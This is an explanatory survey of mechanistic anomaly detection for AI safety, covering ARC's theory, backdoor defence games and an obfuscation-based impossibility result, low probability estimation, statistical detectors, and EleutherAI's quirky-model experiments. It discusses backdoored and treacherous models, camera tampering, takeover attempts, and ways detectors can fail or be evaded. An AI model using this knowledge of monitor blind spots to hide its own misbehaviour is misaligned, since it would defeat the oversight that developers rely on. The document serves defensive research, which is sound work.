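The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n, raises a to the power n, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all composite numbers fail for most choices of a. But a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

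A number n passes the test for every a only if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime divisor is itself. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers such as 561 therefore pass the same test for different reasons, and the test's result can't be used to tell them apart.

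Christiano imagines an AI that has learned the Fermat test and uses it as its definition of "prime". If someone asks it for a large prime with another property that is rare among primes and common among composites, it may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a predictor could compute whether cameras will show a good outcome without computing whether the outcome is good or someone has tampered with the cameras. Searching for plans with good predicted footage would then turn up tampering, and nothing in the predictor could be used to tell the difference.

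Better tests for primes do exist. One looks for unusual square roots of 1. When n is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by n. With 561, the calculation for a = 2 passes through 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 can't be prime.

Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient methods cannot tell apart. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about every possible circuit is very strong, and the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody can say precisely what a distinct mechanism is. A discriminator may also exist without anyone having found it. People had the Fermat test long before they had stronger primality tests, and there is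 no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger ones.

If the claim is false, MAD alone cannot solve ELK. This would also limit other approaches, because training a reporter to be honest can't work if no efficient reporter could recognise tampering, and interpretability can't uncover a distinction that no efficient algorithm computes. Christiano's fallbacks rely on features specific to tampering. For instance, developers might protect sensors so well that tampering couldn't happen by accident, then look for signs of deliberate effort in whatever proposes the plans.

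### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, replaced the vague notion of a distinct mechanism with something they could prove theorems about. Their subject is a backdoor that an attacker plants in a function with outputs 0 and 1, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define success through a game:

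1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. (This ε limits the attacker and is unrelated to the one in Christiano's test.)
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw further inputs.

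A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender can do better only because the trigger is random and the attacker learns it after committing to f. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on a random input instead. This would in effect remove a backdoor rather than insert one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so no defender could tell the two cases apart.

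With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can never give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. The defender's chance of winning can provably approach certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

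The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input. If f* differs from f on very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the prediction tends to match f and differ from f* at the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof bounds the failure rate at about 0.015%.

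Rarer backdoors are thus easier to catch, because a function with a very rare exception is unusual in its class. The guarantee is weaker for large models. The VC dimension of a class of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a huge network the theorem covers only backdoors that change a tiny fraction of outputs. The strategy also checks only whether a relearned function agrees with the original, without examining how the original reached its answer.

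Decision trees allow a defence that examines the model's structure. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the output. Christiano and colleagues show that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender need only check how deep the leaf is. A path with k different questions covers 1/2ᵏ of the inputs. The original and backdoored trees give different outputs on the trigger, and so on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. Suppose the attacker may change the output on only one input in 2⁶⁰. The two paths must then contain at least 60 questions between them, so one contains at least 30. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any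 input whose path has 30 questions or more.

This is the most encouraging of the results for MAD. The detector inspects the route through the tree to the output, takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and needs no examples of normal or bad behaviour. It works because when a decision tree makes an exception for a narrow set of inputs, that narrowness is always visible in the route those inputs take.

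Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing against backdoors in Boolean circuits of polynomial size, meaning circuits whose size grows only moderately with the length of the input. The proof rests on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that a program can rewrite circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour, which is called indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and alters the key so that it no longer reveals the function's value at the trigger input. The attacker then writes the opposite value into the circuit for that one input and obfuscates the whole circuit.

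Neural networks can implement such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient detector can work for every network. The result also makes Christiano's worry about primality tests precise. Each backdoored circuit has a fast discriminator, which checks whether the input equals x*, but the defender has no efficient way to find it.

It is less clear how far this carries over to trained models. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, isn't designed to hide mechanisms, and nobody has shown that it produces obfuscated ones. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, obfuscated weights could, in the worst case, make a finished model hopeless to analyse, so ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

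The game is also easier than the vault problem in two ways. Its trigger is random, whereas a treacherous model could choose when to act. The backdoor also changes the output, and f gives the right answer to compare it with. In the vault, the output is the same picture of a diamond whether or not someone has stolen the diamond.

### When a slow model supplies the answer

ARC's simplified problem, safe distillation, keeps that second advantage. David Matolcsi, who worked on theory at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda, describes it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Developers have a trusted model T that reaches good answers through very long chains of reasoning. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, but worry that it will do so only until it is deployed. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector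 has to find these cases in about the time U takes, without running T.

This removes the philosophical dispute over what counts as a new reason. A nanobot defence is fine if T would have chosen it. The problem also doesn't look hopeless, because U was trained to solve the same tasks, and part of its computation may still produce the right answer when it outputs something else. ARC thinks it would have to solve safe distillation on the way to full MAD.

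Matolcsi doesn't see how T helps in practice. The rough plan, as he understood it, was to find parts of U and T that play the same role, and use them to predict T's answer from U's activations. In his counterexample, U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which follows every line of play to the end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The two often choose the same move. But minimax has no counterpart to a judgement that a king looks exposed, and the network contains nothing like an exhaustive list of games. If no parts correspond, a detector that relies on correspondences can't explain why the models usually agree or detect when U plays badly on purpose.

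He thinks less extreme cases are similarly hopeless. U might answer in a single pass through the network, while T reasons at length, searches the web and consults people. An explanation of their agreement would then have to include facts about what is on the web.

The chess example is a good argument against matching the two models part by part, but detection might still be possible. A detector might find U's own assessment of the best move and compare it with the move U makes. This would work if U's assessment is reliable, but the detector would have to read what U represents, which was the original difficulty, and T would be used only to define success.

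Christiano gave a different account of chess in 2026, in reply to another commenter. A good explanation of a chess network, together with the rules of the game, should let an estimator calculate the network's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games. If the network stops trying in certain positions, the estimate should fall there, though the estimator would never output a statement like "the model isn't trying". The explanation would not have to correspond to minimax. This approach is still an aspiration, and Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

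### From anomalies to rare outputs

By then, ARC was working mainly on estimating how likely an outcome is. In low probability estimation, developers have a detector C that recognises catastrophic outputs, and want to know how often a model will produce one. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) supposes that they can run the model at most 10,000 times. If no run produces a catastrophic output, they cannot tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in a trillion. A model that would cause a catastrophe only when a rare opportunity arose would look the same as a safe one.

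Analyzing a network's structure can reveal risks that are too rare to find by sampling. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability, including on input distributions that an adversary designs to raise it.

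The change of problem gives up the chance to examine each input as it arrives. Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution of test inputs gives those factors an extremely small probability, so the estimated risk is negligible and training against it achieves nothing. An anomaly detector would at least examine that input. ARC accepts that worst-case alignment will need something more sophisticated.

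Matolcsi's larger doubt was whether the method works at all. By his account, in early 2025 ARC had only a theorem in a toy setting and a simple method that did worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event, then corrects for the oversampling. He asked how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words that end in a death threat.

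ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around a more modest standard, the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone estimates a network's average output by running it on m random inputs. The principle is that some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network that isn't much longer than its list of weights. The estimator has to handle questions drawn at random, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

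ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and so about a million possible inputs. A rough argument from its weights puts its average output at 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the estimate for only those hundred inputs and return about 0.0001, unless the explanation accounted for the pattern. This caution makes sense for a model that may be behaving well only because someone is testing it, though it would seem perverse for an ordinary program.

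A stronger version of the claim is that developers can build the explanation alongside the model with about as much compute as training takes. If so, doing both would take roughly twice the compute of training alone.

Most of the progress so far has been on networks with random weights. By 2026, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a random multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, more efficiently than sampling does. It extends the covariance method to more complicated statistics of each layer. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its estimates. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no normal mechanism or tampering to tell apart. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

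### Anomaly detection in ARC's 2026 plans

Matolcsi's broadest objection was that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared that way in its training data. An explanation has to take such facts as given, but then it could also take as given that "the model behaves well when asked to", which would defeat the purpose. Matolcsi saw no principled place to draw the line. He also doubted that an automatic search for explanations, with limited resources, would prioritize the facts that matter for deception. One ARC researcher replied that realistic applications couldn't avoid the problem, and said that false alarms in MAD were among the objections he took most seriously.

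In 2026, ARC gave a bolder answer and no longer wants to accept any fact about computation without explanation, even that losing a queen makes a chess program likely to lose. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and the method should prefer simple ones. It could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that the model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. The search would also no longer have to decide what deserves explaining, because a single explanation, about as large as the network, would cover everything the network learned. ARC conceded another of Matolcsi's points, that if an AI builds a second AI to do its job, nothing guarantees that the second one is aligned.

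These replies make the plan clearer and easier to refute, but also more ambitious, since it now depends on explaining every learned computation in a large network. They contain no account of how a detector would distinguish tampering from a harmless new plan, and they leave the chess objection unanswered.

ARC still says it hopes to achieve mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) but is no longer actively working toward it. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes a pipeline in which developers track structure during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. MAD is an optional part of this pipeline. The author writes that he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda*, an independent research plan, proposes mathematical conjectures meant to state the problem precisely.

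In a footnote to *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director that year, repeats the original idea that explanations should help developers reward a model according to what caused a good-looking observation. He refers readers to an old post for the intuition. ARC has spent little time on this lately because he expects finding explanations at all to be the harder part. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

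Probability estimates could do part of MAD's job. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it. This estimate should rise sharply when a model begins an attempt to take over. It would not rise if the takeover were so thorough that an investigation would find nothing wrong, as in the doctored camera example. He writes that handling this case will still require a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

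## What is taken over from academic anomaly detection

While ARC looked for a definition of "explanation", other researchers began building detectors that don't need one. In a LessWrong post, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) proposed to complement ARC's theory with experiments, building increasingly hard test cases and finding out which methods can handle them. They describe a MAD task as a function f, usually a neural network, with a trusted set and a mixture of untrusted inputs that the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builder may have some untrusted inputs to work with, but no labels for which ones are anomalous, since those would make the task ordinary supervised learning.

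Most working MAD detectors have two parts. One turns what happens inside the network into a list of numbers, called features. The other, a scoring rule, measures how far that list departs from those for trusted inputs. Statisticians have studied this second task for decades. Detectors reuse their scoring rules with few changes, and most of what is new is in the features.

### Four ways to measure distance from normal

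The Mahalanobis distance extends the widget factory's method to measurements that are correlated. Let h be the list of activations for one input, μ the average list over the trusted set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The distance is

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the formula for a point (a, b) becomes d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19. The point (2, 2) has d² = 0.8/0.19, so its distance is 2.05. The point (1, −1) has d² = 3.8/0.19, so its distance is 4.47. In Euclidean distance, (1, −1) is half as far from the average as (2, 2), but it is more anomalous because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

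Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the activations of image classifiers. They computed an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An image's score depends on its distance to the nearest class average. They argued that if the activations for each class followed a normal distribution with the same covariance, the best classifier would have the same form as the network's last layer. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can lead to the same kind of last layer. As a check, they classified images by the nearest average and found that this was about as accurate as the network itself. They also combined scores from several layers, and beat the best earlier detectors of OOD images in all their tests.

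Johnston and colleagues applied the method to language models but dropped the classes. For each layer, they computed one average and one covariance matrix over all the trusted prompts. This loses part of Lee's justification, because trusted prompts may form several clusters. Suppose an activation is always close to −3 when the model answers "no" and close to 3 when it answers "yes", and both answers are equally common. The average is 0, a value that never occurs, yet an input with an activation of 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

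The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this problem by comparing a point only with its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, designed it for databases in which some clusters are denser than others. To score a point p, a program does the following:

1. It finds the k points nearest to p.
2. It measures the distance from p to each neighbour o. If this is shorter than the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, the program uses that longer distance instead, which evens out chance differences among points that are very close together. In symbols, reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.
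3. It calculates the local density of p, which is 1 divided by the average of these distances.
4. It divides the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of p. The result is LOF(p).

A point deep inside a cluster has an LOF of about 1. If the average distance in step 3 is 0.5 for a point and 0.1 for its neighbours, the point's LOF is 5. In a looser cluster, where the neighbours' average distance is 1, a new point with an average distance of 1 has an LOF of about 1, although it is twice as far from its neighbours as the first point. No single distance cut-off would flag the first point and pass the second. In the example with "yes" and "no" answers, an activation of 0 is far from both tight clusters, so its LOF is high.

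The quantum entropy score comes from a defence against backdoors. The defender has trained a classifier on images that an attacker may have tampered with, and wants to find the poisoned ones, remove them and train again. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) treats the images with a given label as a large clean group and a small poisoned one, and looks for the direction in which their activations vary the most. If the groups are far enough apart, this direction runs from one to the other. But the largest variation may instead be among the clean images, for example between close-ups and distant herds in pictures labelled "deer", in which case the method removes the wrong pictures.

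Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, first rescale the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Any direction that still has extra variance probably comes from the poison. They then give each whitened list h the score

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The number α sets how much weight goes to directions with extra variance. At α = 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by the number of dimensions, so all directions count equally. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the most variance counts.

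Suppose two directions have variances of 5 and 1 after whitening. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues use, Q gives the first direction a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and the second a weight of 1. A point three units out then scores 8.8 along the first direction and 0.16 along the second. At α = 0, it scores 4.5 along either. Neither setting α to 0 nor using only the top direction is reliable. Against an attack with a single trigger pixel, using only the top direction left 118 poisoned images undetected, while α = 0 left three. Against a rarer attack that spread its trigger over three pixels, the top direction left five and α = 0 left 22. Setting α to 4 left none undetected in the single-pixel attack and five in the three-pixel attack.

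Johnston and colleagues changed the whitening step to use the covariance of the trusted set, so a direction has extra variance if the test data vary more along it than the trusted data do. This can reveal a faulty rule that affects many test cases in the same way, but other differences can add variance too. In their experiments, the test questions are also harder than the trusted ones, and difficulty may add variance along a direction of its own.

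A fourth measure is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original. The autoencoder is trained on trusted activations, and the anomaly score for a list of activations h is ‖h − D(E(h))‖², where E compresses and D rebuilds. The autoencoder should learn only the regularities of the trusted data and therefore rebuild other lists badly.

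In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the best linear autoencoder with one number in the middle stores how far a point lies along the diagonal on which both activations are equal. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), a squared error of 2. Both results agree with the Mahalanobis distance. But the autoencoder also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, although that point's Mahalanobis distance is 20.5, so reconstruction error can miss an extreme case of a normal pattern. The two measures can be combined, and *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) cites a paper that aims to improve reconstruction-based detectors with the Mahalanobis distance.

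### Features based on what affects the answer

Activations record what the network computed, including much that made no difference to the output. Johnston and colleagues' most important addition is a set of features that measure how much each internal part contributed to the output. They believe they are the first to use such features for anomaly detection.

The direct way to measure a part's contribution is to replace its activation with something neutral, such as its average, and run the model again. For a model with 1,000 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, this takes 1,000 extra runs for every input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which says how fast the output changes with each activation:

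effect ≈ (average activation − actual activation) × gradient.

The output here is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", measured as the difference between the two words' raw scores. Suppose a head's activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5. Replacing the activation with its average would lower the preference for "Yes" by about 1. Johnston and colleagues collected these effects into a list for each layer and scored the list with the Mahalanobis distance or LOF. In one variant, they reset each head to its average along one of its ten main directions of variation at a time. In another, they recorded only the size of the gradient.

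These features come closer to Christiano's idea. Suppose one head in a model adds numbers, another applies a faulty shortcut, and both give the right answer to a particular sum. The effects of the two heads might be −2 and −0.1 on trusted prompts, but −0.1 and −2 on a prompt where the model uses the shortcut. The answer is the same, but it depends on different parts of the model. The estimate can fail, though, because a gradient describes only small changes. If the model gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that a small change to a head's output makes almost no difference, the estimated effect is close to zero, even if removing the head would change the answer.

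Probe shift applies the same idea partway through the network. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here on trusted prompts to predict the model's final answer from one layer's activations. Attribution patching then estimates how much altering the parts in earlier layers would reduce the probe's accuracy. These estimates indicate how the answer takes shape before the last layer.

Another source of features is the sparse autoencoder, which describes activations with a very long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses activations into a short list. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on any trusted prompt. If a prompt activates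 50 features and 12 of them are new, it scores 12. The rule is easy to understand, and a person could look up what those 12 features usually respond to. But an unfamiliar topic also activates new features. The sparse autoencoders had also learned their features from the original language models, before those models were trained to follow the faulty rules, so they may have had no feature for those rules.

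Two further detectors make little use of the trusted set. The first is a probe that Johnston and colleagues trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. This requires guessing what the bad behaviour will resemble, which MAD was supposed to avoid. The second rephrases the question to suggest a particular answer and measures how much the model's answer changes, without using the model's internals.

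Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across many combinations of task and layer. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated almost perfectly with that of LOF (0.97) and of the count of new sparse features (0.99). They conclude that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations support a slightly weaker claim, since two detectors can do equally well on a task while making different mistakes. The correlation was only 0.60 for LOF on attribution features, so those features do seem to pick up something else.

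*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report on the same project at the research group EleutherAI, concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that look only at activations. It calls those baselines "non-mechanistic", which is a stricter use of "mechanistic" than is common in this field. Keenan and colleagues have since stopped using activations. They now measure how the model's error on a new case changes together with its errors on trusted cases when its weights change slightly.

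### What each method takes for granted

A scoring rule can be reused in a new setting where the assumptions that made it work may not hold. The table compares the original uses with Johnston and colleagues' experiments.

| | What counts as normal | How common anomalies may be | What the method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Training images with class labels | Any share of new cases | One new image at a time |
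| Breunig and colleagues | The same data that contain the outliers | Few, and not many alike | Every point in a database |
| Hayase and colleagues | An estimate from data that may be poisoned | A small minority | All training images with one label |
| Johnston and colleagues | A trusted set of easy questions | Any share of new cases | One case, or a whole test set |

A trusted set makes it much easier to estimate the average and covariance of clean activations, because they can be computed directly from the data. Hayase and colleagues have to estimate them without knowing which images are clean. Their estimator is provably accurate if the clean data follow a normal distribution and there are enough of them, but the number required grows with the square of the number of activations. They had 4,096 activations and only 5,000 images per class, so they first had to reduce the activations to far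 fewer dimensions. A trusted set also has to be large enough, because with fewer examples than activations, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis formula can't be applied as it stands.

But the detector depends on the trusted set being clean. Suppose that in the two-activation example, 5% of the trusted set consists of anomalies, split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.8, and the distance of (1, −1) from 4.47 to 3.20. With LOF, if the trusted set contains a tight group of more than k anomalies of the same kind, a new anomaly of that kind has all its nearest neighbours in that group and scores about 1, as a normal point would.

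The rarity of anomalies matters for a similar reason. The defence in *SPECTRE* works because poisoned images are a minority, and Hayase and colleagues also assume a known upper limit on their number. The defence removes 1.5 times as many images as that limit, so at least a third of the removed images are clean. Losing some clean training images does little harm, but each false alarm in a deployed AI system interrupts something or takes up a reviewer's time. The system's overseer also can't assume that anomalies are rare, since a model that changes its behaviour after deployment might behave anomalously in most cases from then on.

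The last column of the table distinguishes online from offline detection. An online detector judges each case as it arrives, using only the trusted set, while an offline detector also has the whole unlabelled test set, which the quantum entropy score requires. Johnston and colleagues tried two other offline scores. One measures how much better a normal distribution fitted to the test data accounts for a case than one fitted to the trusted data. The other starts from those two distributions, then repeatedly reassigns cases between them and refits them. EleutherAI's update reports better results from scoring whole batches than single cases. But offline detection suits situations where developers can tolerate some bad behaviour and reduce it over time. If the first anomaly is a robbery or an attempted takeover, there is no batch of similar cases yet.

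### Unusual activations and different reasons

Academic anomaly detection has long treated unusual data as a clue to how that data was produced. Breunig and colleagues quote the statistician Hawkins, who defined an outlier as an observation that deviates enough "to arouse suspicion that it was generated by a different mechanism". A detector measures the deviation, which then leads someone to suspect a different mechanism.

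Anomaly scores computed from the activations inside a network still measure rarity. Lee and colleagues note that their score, which uses the Mahalanobis distance d(h), is equivalent to the logarithm of a probability density. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, the log density at h is −d(h)²/2 plus a constant, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how rare their activations are. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares densities directly. Neither method takes into account how the output depends on the activations. If a detector reads layer 10 of a network and someone replaces all the later layers with different ones, the reasons for the network's outputs may change completely, but every anomaly score stays the same.

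If a detector reads all the layers, a new mechanism should show up somewhere, but its effect may be too small to notice. Suppose the activations are independent and normally distributed, and a new mechanism shifts one of them by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on average. With two activations, the squared distance normally has a standard deviation of 2, so an increase of 25 is easy to detect. With 4,096 activations, the standard deviation is about 90, so the same increase is well within normal variation.

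Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, argues that this is a general limit. In his example, the anomalies in a collection of bird pictures are birds with very long beaks. A detector that uses only beak length would find them easily, but nobody knows in advance that beak length matters. If the detector also uses species, pose, background and many other attributes, their ordinary variation hides the difference in beaks. In a simplified model, the difference between a detector's rates of correct and false alarms shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes. Hoshen concludes that no single representation suits every task, and that a good detector must be built with prior knowledge of what kind of anomaly to expect. Attribution features can be seen as a modest form of such knowledge, since they leave out any variation that doesn't affect the answer.

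The opposite error occurs when activations are unusual for a reason that doesn't matter. In the first set of tasks Johnston and colleagues used, every prompt that called for proper answers contained the name Alice, and every prompt that called for the faulty rule contained the name Bob. A detector that had learned from Alice prompts could appear to find the faulty rule just by flagging every prompt without that name. When they used many names and tested on names absent from the trusted set, detection became harder on nearly every task. At least part of the earlier success had come from the difference in names, even though the detector read only activations.

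Hoshen describes the purpose of anomaly detection as finding things that are both rare and interesting. Rarity can be defined mathematically, as a probability density below a chosen threshold, but "interestingness" has no mathematical definition, so a density score addresses only rarity. For MAD, the interesting cases are the harmful ones, and Filan presents the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems.

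There is still a good reason to look inside the network. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* found that poisoned images could be separated from clean ones by their activations but not by their pixels. Its proposed explanation is that a trigger predicts the label very well, so training amplifies the network's response to it. Something similar may happen whenever training teaches a model a second way of reaching an answer. It is less clear that looking at activations would help with a model that first betrays its users after deployment, because training would never have rewarded the model's response to an opportunity to betray them.

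### A changed mechanism in the world

The phrase "mechanistic anomaly" also has a different meaning in research on causality, closer to what Hawkins had in mind. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, consider an odd pressure reading from an industrial plant. They call it a measurement anomaly if the sensor is faulty and a mechanistic anomaly if something has changed in the physical process. The mechanism is part of the plant, and no AI model needs to be involved.

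The method distinguishes the true value of each quantity, X*, from the recorded value, X. Normally X* depends on its causes in the usual way, and X equals X*. In a mechanistic anomaly, an outside value replaces X*, and the change can spread to everything that X* affects. In a measurement anomaly, an outside value replaces only X. For example, if a sensor records a rise in pressure but a valve that responds to pressure behaves as though the pressure were normal, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. The method favors explanations with fewer separate failures. It can't distinguish the two kinds of anomaly for a quantity that affects nothing else.

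In the vault example, this terminology is almost the reverse of ARC's. Under Suhr and colleagues' definitions, a doctored camera is a measurement anomaly, because the recorded picture no longer matches the room, but for ARC it is the standard example of a mechanistic anomaly. The methods also use different evidence, since ARC's would examine the model that predicted the footage. If every doctored camera shows an ordinary night, a method that uses only the recorded values has no unusual value to explain.

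### A common set of test cases

Jenner and colleagues accept that MAD has no agreed definition of a mechanistic anomaly, and call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. They hope a standard collection of examples can stand in for a definition in the meantime. Some of the 12 kinds of project they list would supply test cases, such as backdoors that a detector has to catch the first time they fire, or tampered measurements. Another would use pretrained models that already have two distinct ways of producing an output, so researchers wouldn't have to plant the second one. Backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for scheming because a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, while a scheming model might misbehave without ever having practised.

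Other projects concern methods. One is a practical version of Christiano's search for an explanation that fits the trusted data but not the new case. Another would test whether sparse autoencoders help simple anomaly detectors, which would also evaluate the autoencoders without relying on anyone's sense of having understood the model. Others try to break detectors, either by searching for inputs that evade them or by training a model against a detector to see whether the model stops misbehaving or only learns to avoid detection.

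Jenner started *cupbearer*, a Python library, to make results comparable. It specifies what a task must provide and what a detector must accept, so that any detector can run on any task. It also includes training and evaluation scripts and a few baselines. EleutherAI built its experiments on a copy of it. The field around the library is small. According to Ecosyste.ms, the library dates from March 2023, and as of August 2025 it had 22 stars on GitHub and no changes since January 2025.

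A common interface lets researchers compare detectors on a task, but whoever builds the task still decides which cases are anomalous. Jenner and colleagues are seriously concerned that all the tasks with known answers may be poor substitutes for realistic cases. They suggest using many different tasks and making them artificially difficult. They also note that in practice developers might have more information than a standard task provides, such as records of failed tampering attempts, and might then prefer a more specialised method.

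One reader proposed a task that shows how hard it can be to label cases as normal or anomalous. Researchers can search for a string of odd characters that makes a language model give the same answer to any question. If the string forces the answer 170, the model would give 170 for any sum, including 78 + 92, where 170 is correct. The output is then the same as usual, apparently for a different reason. Jenner agreed that such prompts should count as anomalous, but added that when the answer is correct, it may be hard to know how much it came from the string and how much from the model doing the sum.

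## Experiments on models taught a faulty rule

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by planting the anomaly themselves. They fine-tune a language model, called a quirky model, to answer correctly in one context and by a faulty rule in another. Because they choose the contexts, they know which process each answer should have come from and can use this to score a detector. EleutherAI has tested MAD this way since 2023, and its results became less encouraging as the tests became harder.

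### The first quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on questions that mention either Alice or Bob. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and by an unreliable rule for Bob. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob adds without carrying. A model answers yes for both characters when asked whether 23 + 45 is 68. When asked whether 27 + 45 is 72, it answers yes for Alice but no for Bob, whose rule gives 62. Bob's answers are often correct even though his method is wrong.

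The experiments mainly tested whether the model still represents the correct answer when it gives Bob's, and it largely does. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. For example, if the model's own answers separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 1.0 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would mean reaching 0.945.

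Mechanistic anomaly detection is harder if the model also computes the correct answer for Bob, because the normal process is still running and the detector has to detect that something else determines the output. EleutherAI later suggested that a quirky model might compute both characters' answers every time and select one at the end.

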